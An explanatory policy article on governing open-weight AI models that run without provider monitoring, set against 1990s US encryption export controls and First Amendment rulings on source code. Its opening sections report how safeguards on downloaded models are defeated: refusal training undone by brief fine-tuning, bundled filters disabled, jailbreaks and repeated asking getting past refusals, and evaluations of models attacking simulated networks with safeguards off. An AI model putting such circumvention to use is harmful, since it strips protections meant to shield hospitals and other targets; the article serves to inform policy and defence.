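# Governing AI models that run outside any provider's monitoring

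## What a provider can no longer do once a model is downloaded

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and software that does arithmetic with them. Developers produce the weights through training, which takes a great deal of computing power, but the result is a file. Anyone who has that file and the matching software has the working model.

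Companies offer models to the public in two ways. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only this way. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, whatever the licence says about permitted uses. Meta, Google and OpenAI have published open-weight models, but the most capable ones now come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

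Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on hardware they own or rent. The model is then self-hosted, and no provider sees the conversations. Many people instead pay a company to host an open-weight model, and that company can log and filter requests much as OpenAI does. But a customer who dislikes the filtering can run the same model somewhere else.

Most of the ways to stop a model from helping with a crime depend on a company standing between the user and the model. In *Local AI Governance*, a review of the field, Sokhansanj (2025) argued that regulation has the same weakness, because lawmakers have mostly assumed that AI runs in large, visible data centres.

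Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests. Developers commonly do this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, often on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can also add abilities, and anyone with the weights can use it to remove refusals.

### One harmful request, hosted and self-hosted

Suppose a man wants to break into a hospital's network. He asks a model for a working exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine) for the hospital's remote-login system.

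On a hosted service he first needs an account, which gives the provider an email address and usually a payment method. He may need more than that to use the models that are best at hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using theirs, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An input filter, typically a smaller model, then checks his request for signs of misuse and can block it. If the request gets through, the main model may still decline it because of its refusal training. If the model answers, an output filter checks the answer before he sees it.

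The service can also log the exchange. Software and sometimes staff review the logs, and they can catch things that no filter would, such as twenty questions that each look like homework but together amount to an attack plan. The provider can then ban the user and fix whatever let him through. The fix reaches every user at once because every copy of the model runs on machines the provider controls. If the problem is serious enough, the provider can withdraw the model.

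None of these layers is very reliable alone. He can lie when he signs up, reword the request, or spread it over several accounts. But he has to keep getting past all of them while leaving records on someone else's computer.

If the same man uses a downloaded model, he needs no account. A website may have recorded the download, but he could also have copied the file from a friend. There are no filters unless he installs them. Some developers publish filters alongside the weights, but *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, describes these as trivial to disable. They can still prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and save work for companies that build products on the model, but they won't stop him. Any log sits on his own disk, and nobody reviews it. There is no service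 to ban him from, and he can ignore any corrected version the developer publishes.

Refusal training is the only safeguard on the list that stays with the model after download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes it as often easy for anyone with the weights to reverse. According to the 2025 overview, a few dozen training examples can, within minutes, undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering.

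Often he would not have to go to that trouble. When AISI gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison is not neutral, but it fits what the government testers found with other open-weight models.

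### Why nobody can take a release back

A provider can withdraw a hosted model by switching it off, but to withdraw an open-weight model it would have to find and delete every copy. It has no list of who holds the copies, and each one works as well as the original and can be copied again.

People also compress, merge, retrain and rename published models. A search for the original file would miss the resulting copies, which are called derivative models. Sokhansanj describes two common methods of making them. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 3 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. The company Unsloth quantised DeepSeek-R1, a model built for data-centre servers, so that it could run on high-end consumer machines. Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. DeepSeek itself used R1's output in this way to improve small models from Meta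 and Alibaba.

A developer who regrets releasing a model can stop offering the download, which according to AISI slows the spread, and can release a safer and better replacement so that people lose interest in the old version. Neither step stops someone who already has the file and wants it for the use the developer is worried about. Testing therefore has to happen before release. AISI recommends that testers get full access to the weights and deliberately fine-tune the model for harm, since users will be able to do the same. It also suggests releasing in stages, with restricted access before the weights are made available.

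### Five points at which a rule can act

Without a provider, a government, a company or a court can still intervene at several points. These points differ in who has to comply and in how an unwilling person can get around the intervention.

- Release: whether a developer publishes the weights at all, when, and after what tests. This is the only point that comes before the first uncontrolled copy exists. But a rule binds only the developers within its reach, and a model published abroad downloads just as easily.
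- Distribution: the websites that store and pass on copies. Removing a file from a large site makes it harder to find for casual users. A determined one needs only a single surviving copy.
- Hardware: the chips and rented servers that run the model. Control here depends on size, since the largest models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, and small or compressed ones may run on a laptop.
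- Use: laws against doing certain things with a model, or against having certain models. Such a law can reach people at home, provided that somebody first finds out what they are doing.
- Harm: the thing under attack. A hospital that has patched its remote-login software is safe from that exploit whether the attacker used a self-hosted model, a hosted one or no AI at all.

Controls at the first three points burden everyone who wants the model, and most of those people do not plan to use it for crime.

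### Why people run models themselves

Privacy is the reason cited most often for running models locally in regulated work. A hosted provider can log every prompt and response, which makes misuse visible, but a doctor or lawyer may be unable to accept that logging. Sokhansanj describes researchers who used local models to remove patients' identities from radiology reports, and lawyers who fear that a provider's logs could leak client confidences or lead to the loss of legal privilege in court.

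Cost is less simple. Running a model at home avoids the provider's fees, but someone has to buy the computer. Open-weight models do tend to be cheaper even when a company hosts them. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. (V4-Pro also got less far in that test, so this is not the price of equal work.)

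A provider can raise the price of a model it hosts, change the model's behaviour or retire it, and a business or laboratory that depends on the old version has no say. A downloaded copy does not change, so users can keep relying on it, but a bad release is permanent for the same reason. Users can also avoid restrictions they consider too broad, for example on political topics, and fine-tune the model for their own work.

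Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of AISI's own. Defenders can use them too. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (August 2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

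### How far open-weight models lag behind

That argument depends partly on timing. If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, defenders can use them to find and repair flaws before the same ability becomes available in models that no provider monitors. This head start, called the capability lag, is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

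In its July 2026 study, AISI measured how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones at hacking, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. A technically minded non-expert could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for ten or more years of experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a four-month lag that held at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months.

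The second was a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must plan and carry out the rest alone. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

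AISI notes several limits to this finding. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer network simulations than narrow tasks. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, the result does not show whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The testers also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter, and the findings do not carry over to other abilities such as biology. One could add that AISI has not fully published the tests behind the 2025 baseline. But the four-month figure has support from AISI's American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

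With newer models, the lag between closed and open-weight models depends on how it is measured. Later in July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, just before its planned open-weight release. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it completed all 32 steps of the attack in one attempt out of ten. The first closed model to do so was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, so the lag was about three months measured by first success. It was longer by other measures. The best closed models finished the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 of the flaws on average.

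GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. CAISI estimated that it was around four months behind leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October. Epoch combines several hacking benchmarks into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on that index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warned that some scores are based on only a few tests.

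Much of the difference between the two estimates may come from how each measures the lag. Epoch seems to have counted back from late October, whereas AISI compares release dates. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so Epoch's scores would give a lag of roughly four or five months by AISI's method. Both methods are legitimate. Comparing release dates shows how quickly open-weight developers catch up with a given model, while counting back from today shows how far behind they are now, a gap that grows every month until the next open-weight release.

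The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. In tests of general abilities rather than hacking, Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, while CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind.

Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. The public can use these models only through OpenAI's servers, with the safeguards on. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one would be able to do the same in the first half of 2027, though AISI cautioned in July that its measurements could not predict whether open-weight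 developers would match the latest jumps.

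## US export controls on encryption, 1991 to 2000

In the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption software, another kind of file that anyone could copy and run at home. The software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and companies wanted it as protection against thieves and spies, but police and intelligence agencies worried that it would also hide criminals and hostile governments from wiretaps. Americans could use any encryption they liked inside the country but generally needed permission to export it.

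### Encryption on the munitions list

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was largely alone in the field of cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). A committee of 16 experts, 13 of them with security clearances, wrote the study. As commercial demand grew, export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption. They also let the government watch and influence what companies built, because companies had to show officials any product they wanted to export.

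The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons. The department could take as long as it liked to decide on an export application and could refuse it on very general grounds, and no court could review the decision. The Commerce Department ran a less strict system for goods with both civilian and military uses. It had to decide within 120 days, give specific grounds for refusal and consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere. Software companies therefore wanted their products on the Commerce list. Officials moved some products to that list, such as those that only checked a user's identity, and let banks use strong encryption for financial transactions.

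It was unclear what counted as an export, for example whether an American who put a program on a US server had exported it if a German downloaded it. The National Research Council found no formal answer, only a State Department letter from March 1994. The letter apparently allowed a person to post encryption software if the name of its directory changed every few minutes and a public file gave the current name, with a notice that the software was for US and Canadian use only.

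### PGP and the investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991 and gave it away. That June someone posted it to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and copies appeared on computers overseas. Around 1993 federal prosecutors began to investigate how they had got there. The government classed PGP as a munition, and exporting it without a licence carried a prison term of up to 51 months, as Arthur reported in The Independent.

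Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and charged nobody over the posting. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, made the prosecutors' letter public in a *News Release* (1996).

A conviction would not have recovered any copies, but the investigation may have discouraged other people from publishing encryption. The National Research Council judged that small companies, which had no export lawyers, were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products for fear of breaking the rules.

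### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed giving the public strong telephone encryption that police could still decrypt. The NSA had designed a chip, called Clipper, that scrambled calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement known as key escrow. The chip also sent a short block of data with every call to identify itself. Police with legal authority to tap the line could use that block to request the two halves and decrypt the call.

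Few private customers wanted the Clipper chip, and because it was voluntary, a criminal could buy something else. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also showed that a user could forge the identifying block to shut out the police while keeping the strong encryption.

The National Research Council argued that making escrow compulsory would not have solved this. People could encrypt a message themselves before passing it through the approved device, or download other software from foreign sites. It can also be hard to prove that a file is encrypted, because compressed data looks similar. Clipper's algorithm was also secret, which more or less ruled out a software version, since a skilled opponent can work out an algorithm by taking the program apart.

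The administration kept pursuing escrow through the export rules. In August 1995 it offered easier export for software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided that someone held a spare key the authorities could obtain.

### The 40-bit limit

The government had more success with the encryption that came with browsers and office software, which most people used rather than choosing a separate program. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, mass-market software could move to the Commerce list if it used one of two approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits and prevented users from altering the encryption. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

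A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who captures an encrypted message can try keys one after another until one produces readable text.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, broke the export-grade encryption on a message sent with Netscape's browser. The message was a mock order to Netscape's online shop, with an invented name and address. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the key in 8 days, after trying a little more than half the possibilities. He pointed out that many people had access to that much computing power. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same, also in 8 days, with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys per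 second. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would need to try every key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

On average, the attacker finds the key after trying half the possibilities. Adding machines helps against a 56-bit key, the length used in DES, the US government's standard for unclassified data. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Adding machines makes no practical difference against a 128-bit key, because even a billion of the student's computers would need about a million times the age of the universe.

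Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in US shops, but it could offer only the weaker 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was more convenient, so most Americans had the weaker version.

### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered that all non-military encryption be transferred to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. Commerce published its interim rule in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December.

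Under the EAR, an exporter first checks whether the rules cover the item. If they do, the exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical features. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Exceptions allow many exports without an individual licence.

The published exclusion removes most software that is already public from export controls at the first step. Someone who puts a free program on an open website usually needs no licence, because anyone can already get it.

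President Clinton's *Executive Order 13026* denied encryption software this exclusion. Under the order, the government controlled such software because of its "functional capacity", not because of any information it might convey. People can learn from source code, the form in which programmers write a program, but a computer can also turn it into a working tool. Posting the code online therefore did not exempt it from the rules, and could itself count as an export unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it.

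Companies gained much less freedom from the move to Commerce than they had hoped for. The order exempted encryption from one of the Commerce system's main attractions, a rule that controls be relaxed when foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, also gained a seat on the committee that reviewed applications.

The EAR did not restrict printed code, continuing an odd distinction from the munitions rules. In 1994 officials had allowed the unrestricted export of a cryptography textbook containing complete programs, but had required a licence for a diskette with the same programs. PGP's supporters used this distinction to export the program's source code legally in books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of one version, corrected the scanning errors and released a working program. The work was tedious, but it made the program available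 abroad despite the restriction on electronic copies.

The administration continued to push for spare keys. In 1997 and 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products without them, on condition that the companies worked on products with key recovery, a looser form of escrow. Meanwhile, Congress considered bills to relax the controls. The Senate Commerce Committee approved one of them, the PROTECT Act, in 1999, but the bill went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

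In September 1999 the administration announced that it would relax the controls much more broadly, and the changes took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length abroad after a single government review. People could post free source code online if they told the government where to find it. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products in advance, required reports after export, and could examine sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

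### Evidence from the 1990s

Supporters of the controls pointed out that few companies abroad used encryption and that much of the traffic the government intercepted was unencrypted. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had contributed to this. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in, so customers often had only the weak encryption that American products offered.

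But few Americans used encryption either, though no law stopped them, so the controls cannot fully explain the low use abroad. The committee thought that the export rules and ignorance of the risks both played a part. The controls also had little effect on some of the most important targets, since major powers designed their own ciphers.

Critics of the controls relied on counts of foreign encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey based at George Washington University, identified 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, compared with 656 from 29 countries in an earlier survey in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. The survey also counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products. The team updated an existing database mainly by searching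 the web, but also by reading trade publications and asking for information on internet mailing lists.

The survey is good evidence that a determined foreign buyer could find strong encryption. It is much weaker evidence of how many people used it, because it counts a product with ten customers the same as one with ten million. The survey received funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, and two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, which by then owned PGP.

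Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and US products comparable in quality on average. Three years earlier, the National Research Council had examined brochures and manuals for foreign products and found several elementary mistakes. One British product accepted a single-character key. But the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better.

The controls also helped some foreign competitors. Hoffman and colleagues cite a government advisory panel's account of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers. Within about four years it had half the European internet banking market. Nobody could reliably estimate the total loss to American companies. The National Research Council's estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions.

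The committee recommended in 1996 that the government relax the controls gradually, starting by making 56-bit DES easy to export, but keep some of them. It accepted that strong encryption would eventually spread everywhere, and saw the remaining controls as a way to give intelligence agencies time to adjust.

### FREAK and Logjam

Part of the harm became visible only in 2015. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method and a key for the session. The 1990s rules limited the session key in exported products to 40 bits and generally limited the numbers used to exchange that key to 512 bits. These numbers have to be much longer than session keys because mathematicians know faster ways to attack them than trying every possibility. American servers had to support the weak methods to communicate with exported browsers, and many still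 did fifteen years after the rules changed.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which someone who could intercept a connection altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server then sent back a 512-bit key. The browser had not requested such a weak key and should have rejected it, but a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker could then crack the key within hours and read or change the traffic. Because servers usually kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, one cracked key could expose many visitors. One group cracked the key of the NSA's public website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). This let them insert content into the site but gave them no access to the NSA's internal network.

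Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet for servers that still accepted the weak keys. On 3 March, such servers made up 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted, and 9.6% of the million most popular web domains. Website owners soon cut the first figure to 6.5%. On 10 March, the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still exposed.

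Logjam followed two months later. It exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself, so it also threatened browsers without the FREAK bug. It attacked Diffie-Hellman, a method that uses a large prime number to let two computers agree on a secret over an open line. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), showed that an attacker could do most of the computation once for each prime. After a week of computation on a 512-bit prime, they could break an individual connection in about a minute. Two primes covered 92% of the vulnerable popular sites. They scanned the internet and found that 8.4% of secure sites among the top million domains were vulnerable, along with 3.4% of all servers with trusted certificates. Among mail servers that could encrypt messages to one another, the share was 14.8%, according to their summary.

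These are shares of servers that attackers could have exploited, and the scans could not show whether anyone had. The export rules were also only partly to blame. The more common of the two primes entered Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005, five years after the liberalisation. Programmers could have removed export-grade encryption by then but kept it for compatibility. Still, it existed only because of the rules, and it was hard to get rid of. In a 2016 talk, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian reported that 2% of trusted servers were still open to FREAK and 1% to Logjam. Another 16% were open to DROWN, a third attack with roots in export encryption.

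### Determined users and everyone else

PGP's spread around the world showed that the controls failed against people who knew they wanted strong encryption and were prepared to look for it. Those people could download PGP, buy a foreign product or type in a program from a book. They included many of the people whose communications the government most wanted to intercept.

For years, the controls had a large effect on everyone else, who used the default settings. Weak defaults help an intelligence agency because many of its targets are careless. The value of what the NSA learned this way is secret, so nobody outside the government can properly weigh it against the harm. But that harm fell on millions of people who were no threat to anyone, including Americans the rules were never meant to restrict. The controls probably gained the agencies several years, and might have done so with less harm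 if they had not relied on putting deliberately weak encryption into products that everyone used.

### How model weights differ from encryption

The National Research Council observed that encryption software was easy to copy and send across borders. One copy abroad could supply any number of users. The same is true of published model weights.

Language models are harder to make than encryption software. One programmer could write PGP from published mathematics, and a ban on exporting the program could not keep that knowledge inside the United States. The methods for training a language model are also widely known, but the computing power required limits the number of producers, and governments can control the chips that supply it. This control is less effective once a model's weights are public, because derivative models cost far less to make.

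The 40-bit limit was effective because American companies dominated the world software market. The leading open-weight models, however, are Chinese, so US export rules cannot restrict them in the same way. This limits what any American rule on exporting weights could achieve, including the short-lived rule of 2025.

Large AI models have too many weights to export as a printed book, as was done with PGP's source code. DeepSeek-R1 has about 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, two printed characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, they would fill around 450 million pages. Yet someone with a fast home connection of one gigabit per second could download the file in an hour and a half. Running the model is harder than running PGP, which worked on an ordinary 1990s computer.

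Model weights are also easier to modify than exported encryption software was. The 1992 agreement required software that users could not alter, and companies usually exported only object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which is difficult to modify. Published weights have no form that is similarly hard to modify, so refusal training is a weaker restriction than the 40-bit limit was.

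Perhaps the biggest difference between encryption and model weights is who gains from wide use. Encryption mainly protects its users and the people they talk to, since a conversation is only as secure as its weaker end. It can hide a crime, but it cannot find a way into a hospital's network. A model that is good at hacking can find one, either for an attacker or for a hospital trying to fix the flaw first. The argument for letting encryption spread therefore doesn't settle whether model weights should spread too.

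Open-weight models also have acceptable substitutes more often than strong encryption did. Someone who cannot download one can usually get similar help from a hosted model, unless they need privacy or want to modify the model itself. A person denied strong encryption had no equivalent, because a version the government could read would not have given them the confidentiality they wanted.

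## Court rulings on whether code is speech

Three Americans who each wanted to publish a program's source code or send it abroad sued the government over the encryption export rules. They argued that they had a right to do so under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. An American law restricting the release of model weights would probably face the same challenge, and lawyers on both sides already argue from these cases.

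A court first has to decide whether the rule restricts speech. If it doesn't, the government usually needs only a rational reason for it. If it does, judges apply strict scrutiny when the rule targets speech for its message. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it often fails. Judges apply intermediate scrutiny when the rule is aimed at something other than the message. The Supreme Court set out this test in 1968, when it upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it may restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

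### Karn's book and diskette

In 1994, the State Department cleared Bruce Schneier's cryptography textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, for export after Philip Karn, an engineer, asked about it. A week later, Karn asked about a diskette containing the source code printed in Part Five of the book, and officials classed the diskette as a munition. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

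In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the government. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the source code on the diskette. He then applied intermediate scrutiny, because officials had restricted the diskette to protect their ability to read foreign messages and did not object to any idea in the code.

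Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing, since foreigners could already get the same algorithms from the book or the internet. Richey refused to examine this argument because he considered the matter a foreign policy judgment for the president. He added only that, without the controls, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. He also thought it rational to treat the diskette more strictly than the book, because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

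### Bernstein and the licence to publish

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The State Department restricted the export of encryption programs but not of one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short value from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, and with Snuffle he showed how to build an encryption system out of a hash function. He described the method in an academic paper, a set of English instructions and less than four pages of source code. The department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. In June 1995, four months after he sued, it said the paper didn't need one.

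Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. That December she found the State Department's licensing rules unconstitutional. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's replacement rules, which treated encryption more strictly than other software.

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where a three-judge panel upheld Patel's decision 2–1 in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority relied on the difference between source code, which other programmers can read, and the object code that a computer runs. Cryptographers had testified that they used source code to explain methods to one another, much as economists use graphs, and the government had offered no evidence against this. The majority took no position on object code,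 because Snuffle did not involve any. It also stressed that much software is not expressive.

The government argued that it was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas in it. The majority answered that expression does not lose its protection just because it also has a function. It pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not allow officials to license speech. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought that people mostly exported encryption code to give others a tool for keeping messages secret, and that very few wanted to discuss it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but not challenge them on everyone's behalf.

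The majority struck down the rules because of the way the licensing worked. A requirement to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which US courts presume unconstitutional. An official who can refuse permission for almost any reason can silence people he dislikes, and people may censor themselves to avoid a refusal. A licensing scheme can overcome the presumption if it puts firm limits on officials. The Supreme Court described the necessary safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship:

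- Officials must decide within a short, fixed period.
- The applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
- The government must go to court itself if it wants to suppress the speech, and must prove its case there.

Judges disagree about whether the government must always be the one to go to court, but the export rules failed either way. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred an application to the president. An internal appeal had to finish only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the outcome. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the majority considered hardly any limit.

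The government can also justify a prior restraint by proving that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the nation. It did not claim this about Snuffle.

### How the Bernstein case ended

Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's chief judge withdrew the opinion by an order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), because a majority of the court's judges had voted to rehear the case. The government relaxed the export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein then challenged the new rules.

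Accounts of how Bernstein's case ended differ. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* says that Judge Patel ruled against him on 8 July 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning that he had not shown the kind of injury a court can remedy. Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, says that she dismissed the case as unripe, or brought too early. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) says that the State Department settled with him, but the case history does not support this.

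Patel dismissed the case in October 2003 because she concluded that Bernstein faced no concrete threat, according to a press release by Bernstein (2003), *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, and a CNET report by McCullagh (2003), *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*. At a hearing a year earlier, a Justice Department lawyer had promised that the government would not enforce parts of the rules against researchers. Patel told Bernstein he could come back if a concrete threat arose, and she never decided whether the revised rules were constitutional.

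*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on a law blog, accused the government of relaxing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The dates fit that claim, since President Clinton moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department shortly before Patel's December 1996 ruling, and the 2000 changes came before the rehearing. But software companies and members of Congress were also pressing for looser rules, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

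### Junger and the precedents that remain

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed export licences. He could export the printed first chapter of his textbook without a licence, but he would need one for an electronic copy containing the restricted code. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, finding encryption code "inherently functional".

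In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They said that what the code can do becomes relevant afterward, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it.

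The judges pointed to intermediate scrutiny as the test, but they expected more from the government than Richey had. It would have to show that the harms were real and that the rules would "in fact alleviate" them directly and materially. The evidence did not settle this. Because the rules had just changed, the judges sent the case back without deciding whether the government could enforce them.

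*Junger* is the only one of these rulings that still binds other courts, and only the federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Judges there must accept that the First Amendment covers source code, though they can still uphold a restriction on it. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion, so it binds no court, even in California, where most leading American AI developers have their headquarters. District court decisions such as Richey's and Patel's never bind judges in other cases. Richey's ruling did not end Karn's case, which an appeals court sent back in 1997 after the controls had moved to the Commerce Department.

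Judges elsewhere can still adopt the reasoning in *Bernstein*. The Second Circuit cited the case in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) but upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. None of the encryption cases dealt with anything like model weights.

### The dispute over model weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect the distribution of weights. People write source code partly so that others can read it, whereas weights serve mainly to make a machine do something. He illustrates this by printing the source code for a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little of the programming language Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the weights do without running the model or analysing it with other software.

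He also uses an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the *Junger* ruling. The best way to explain a new padlock design may be to give someone the padlock and let them take it apart. By the reasoning in *Junger*, the padlock would be speech, since it is an efficient way to communicate ideas about itself. Robbing a bank would also be speech, since it is a good way to teach someone how to rob one.

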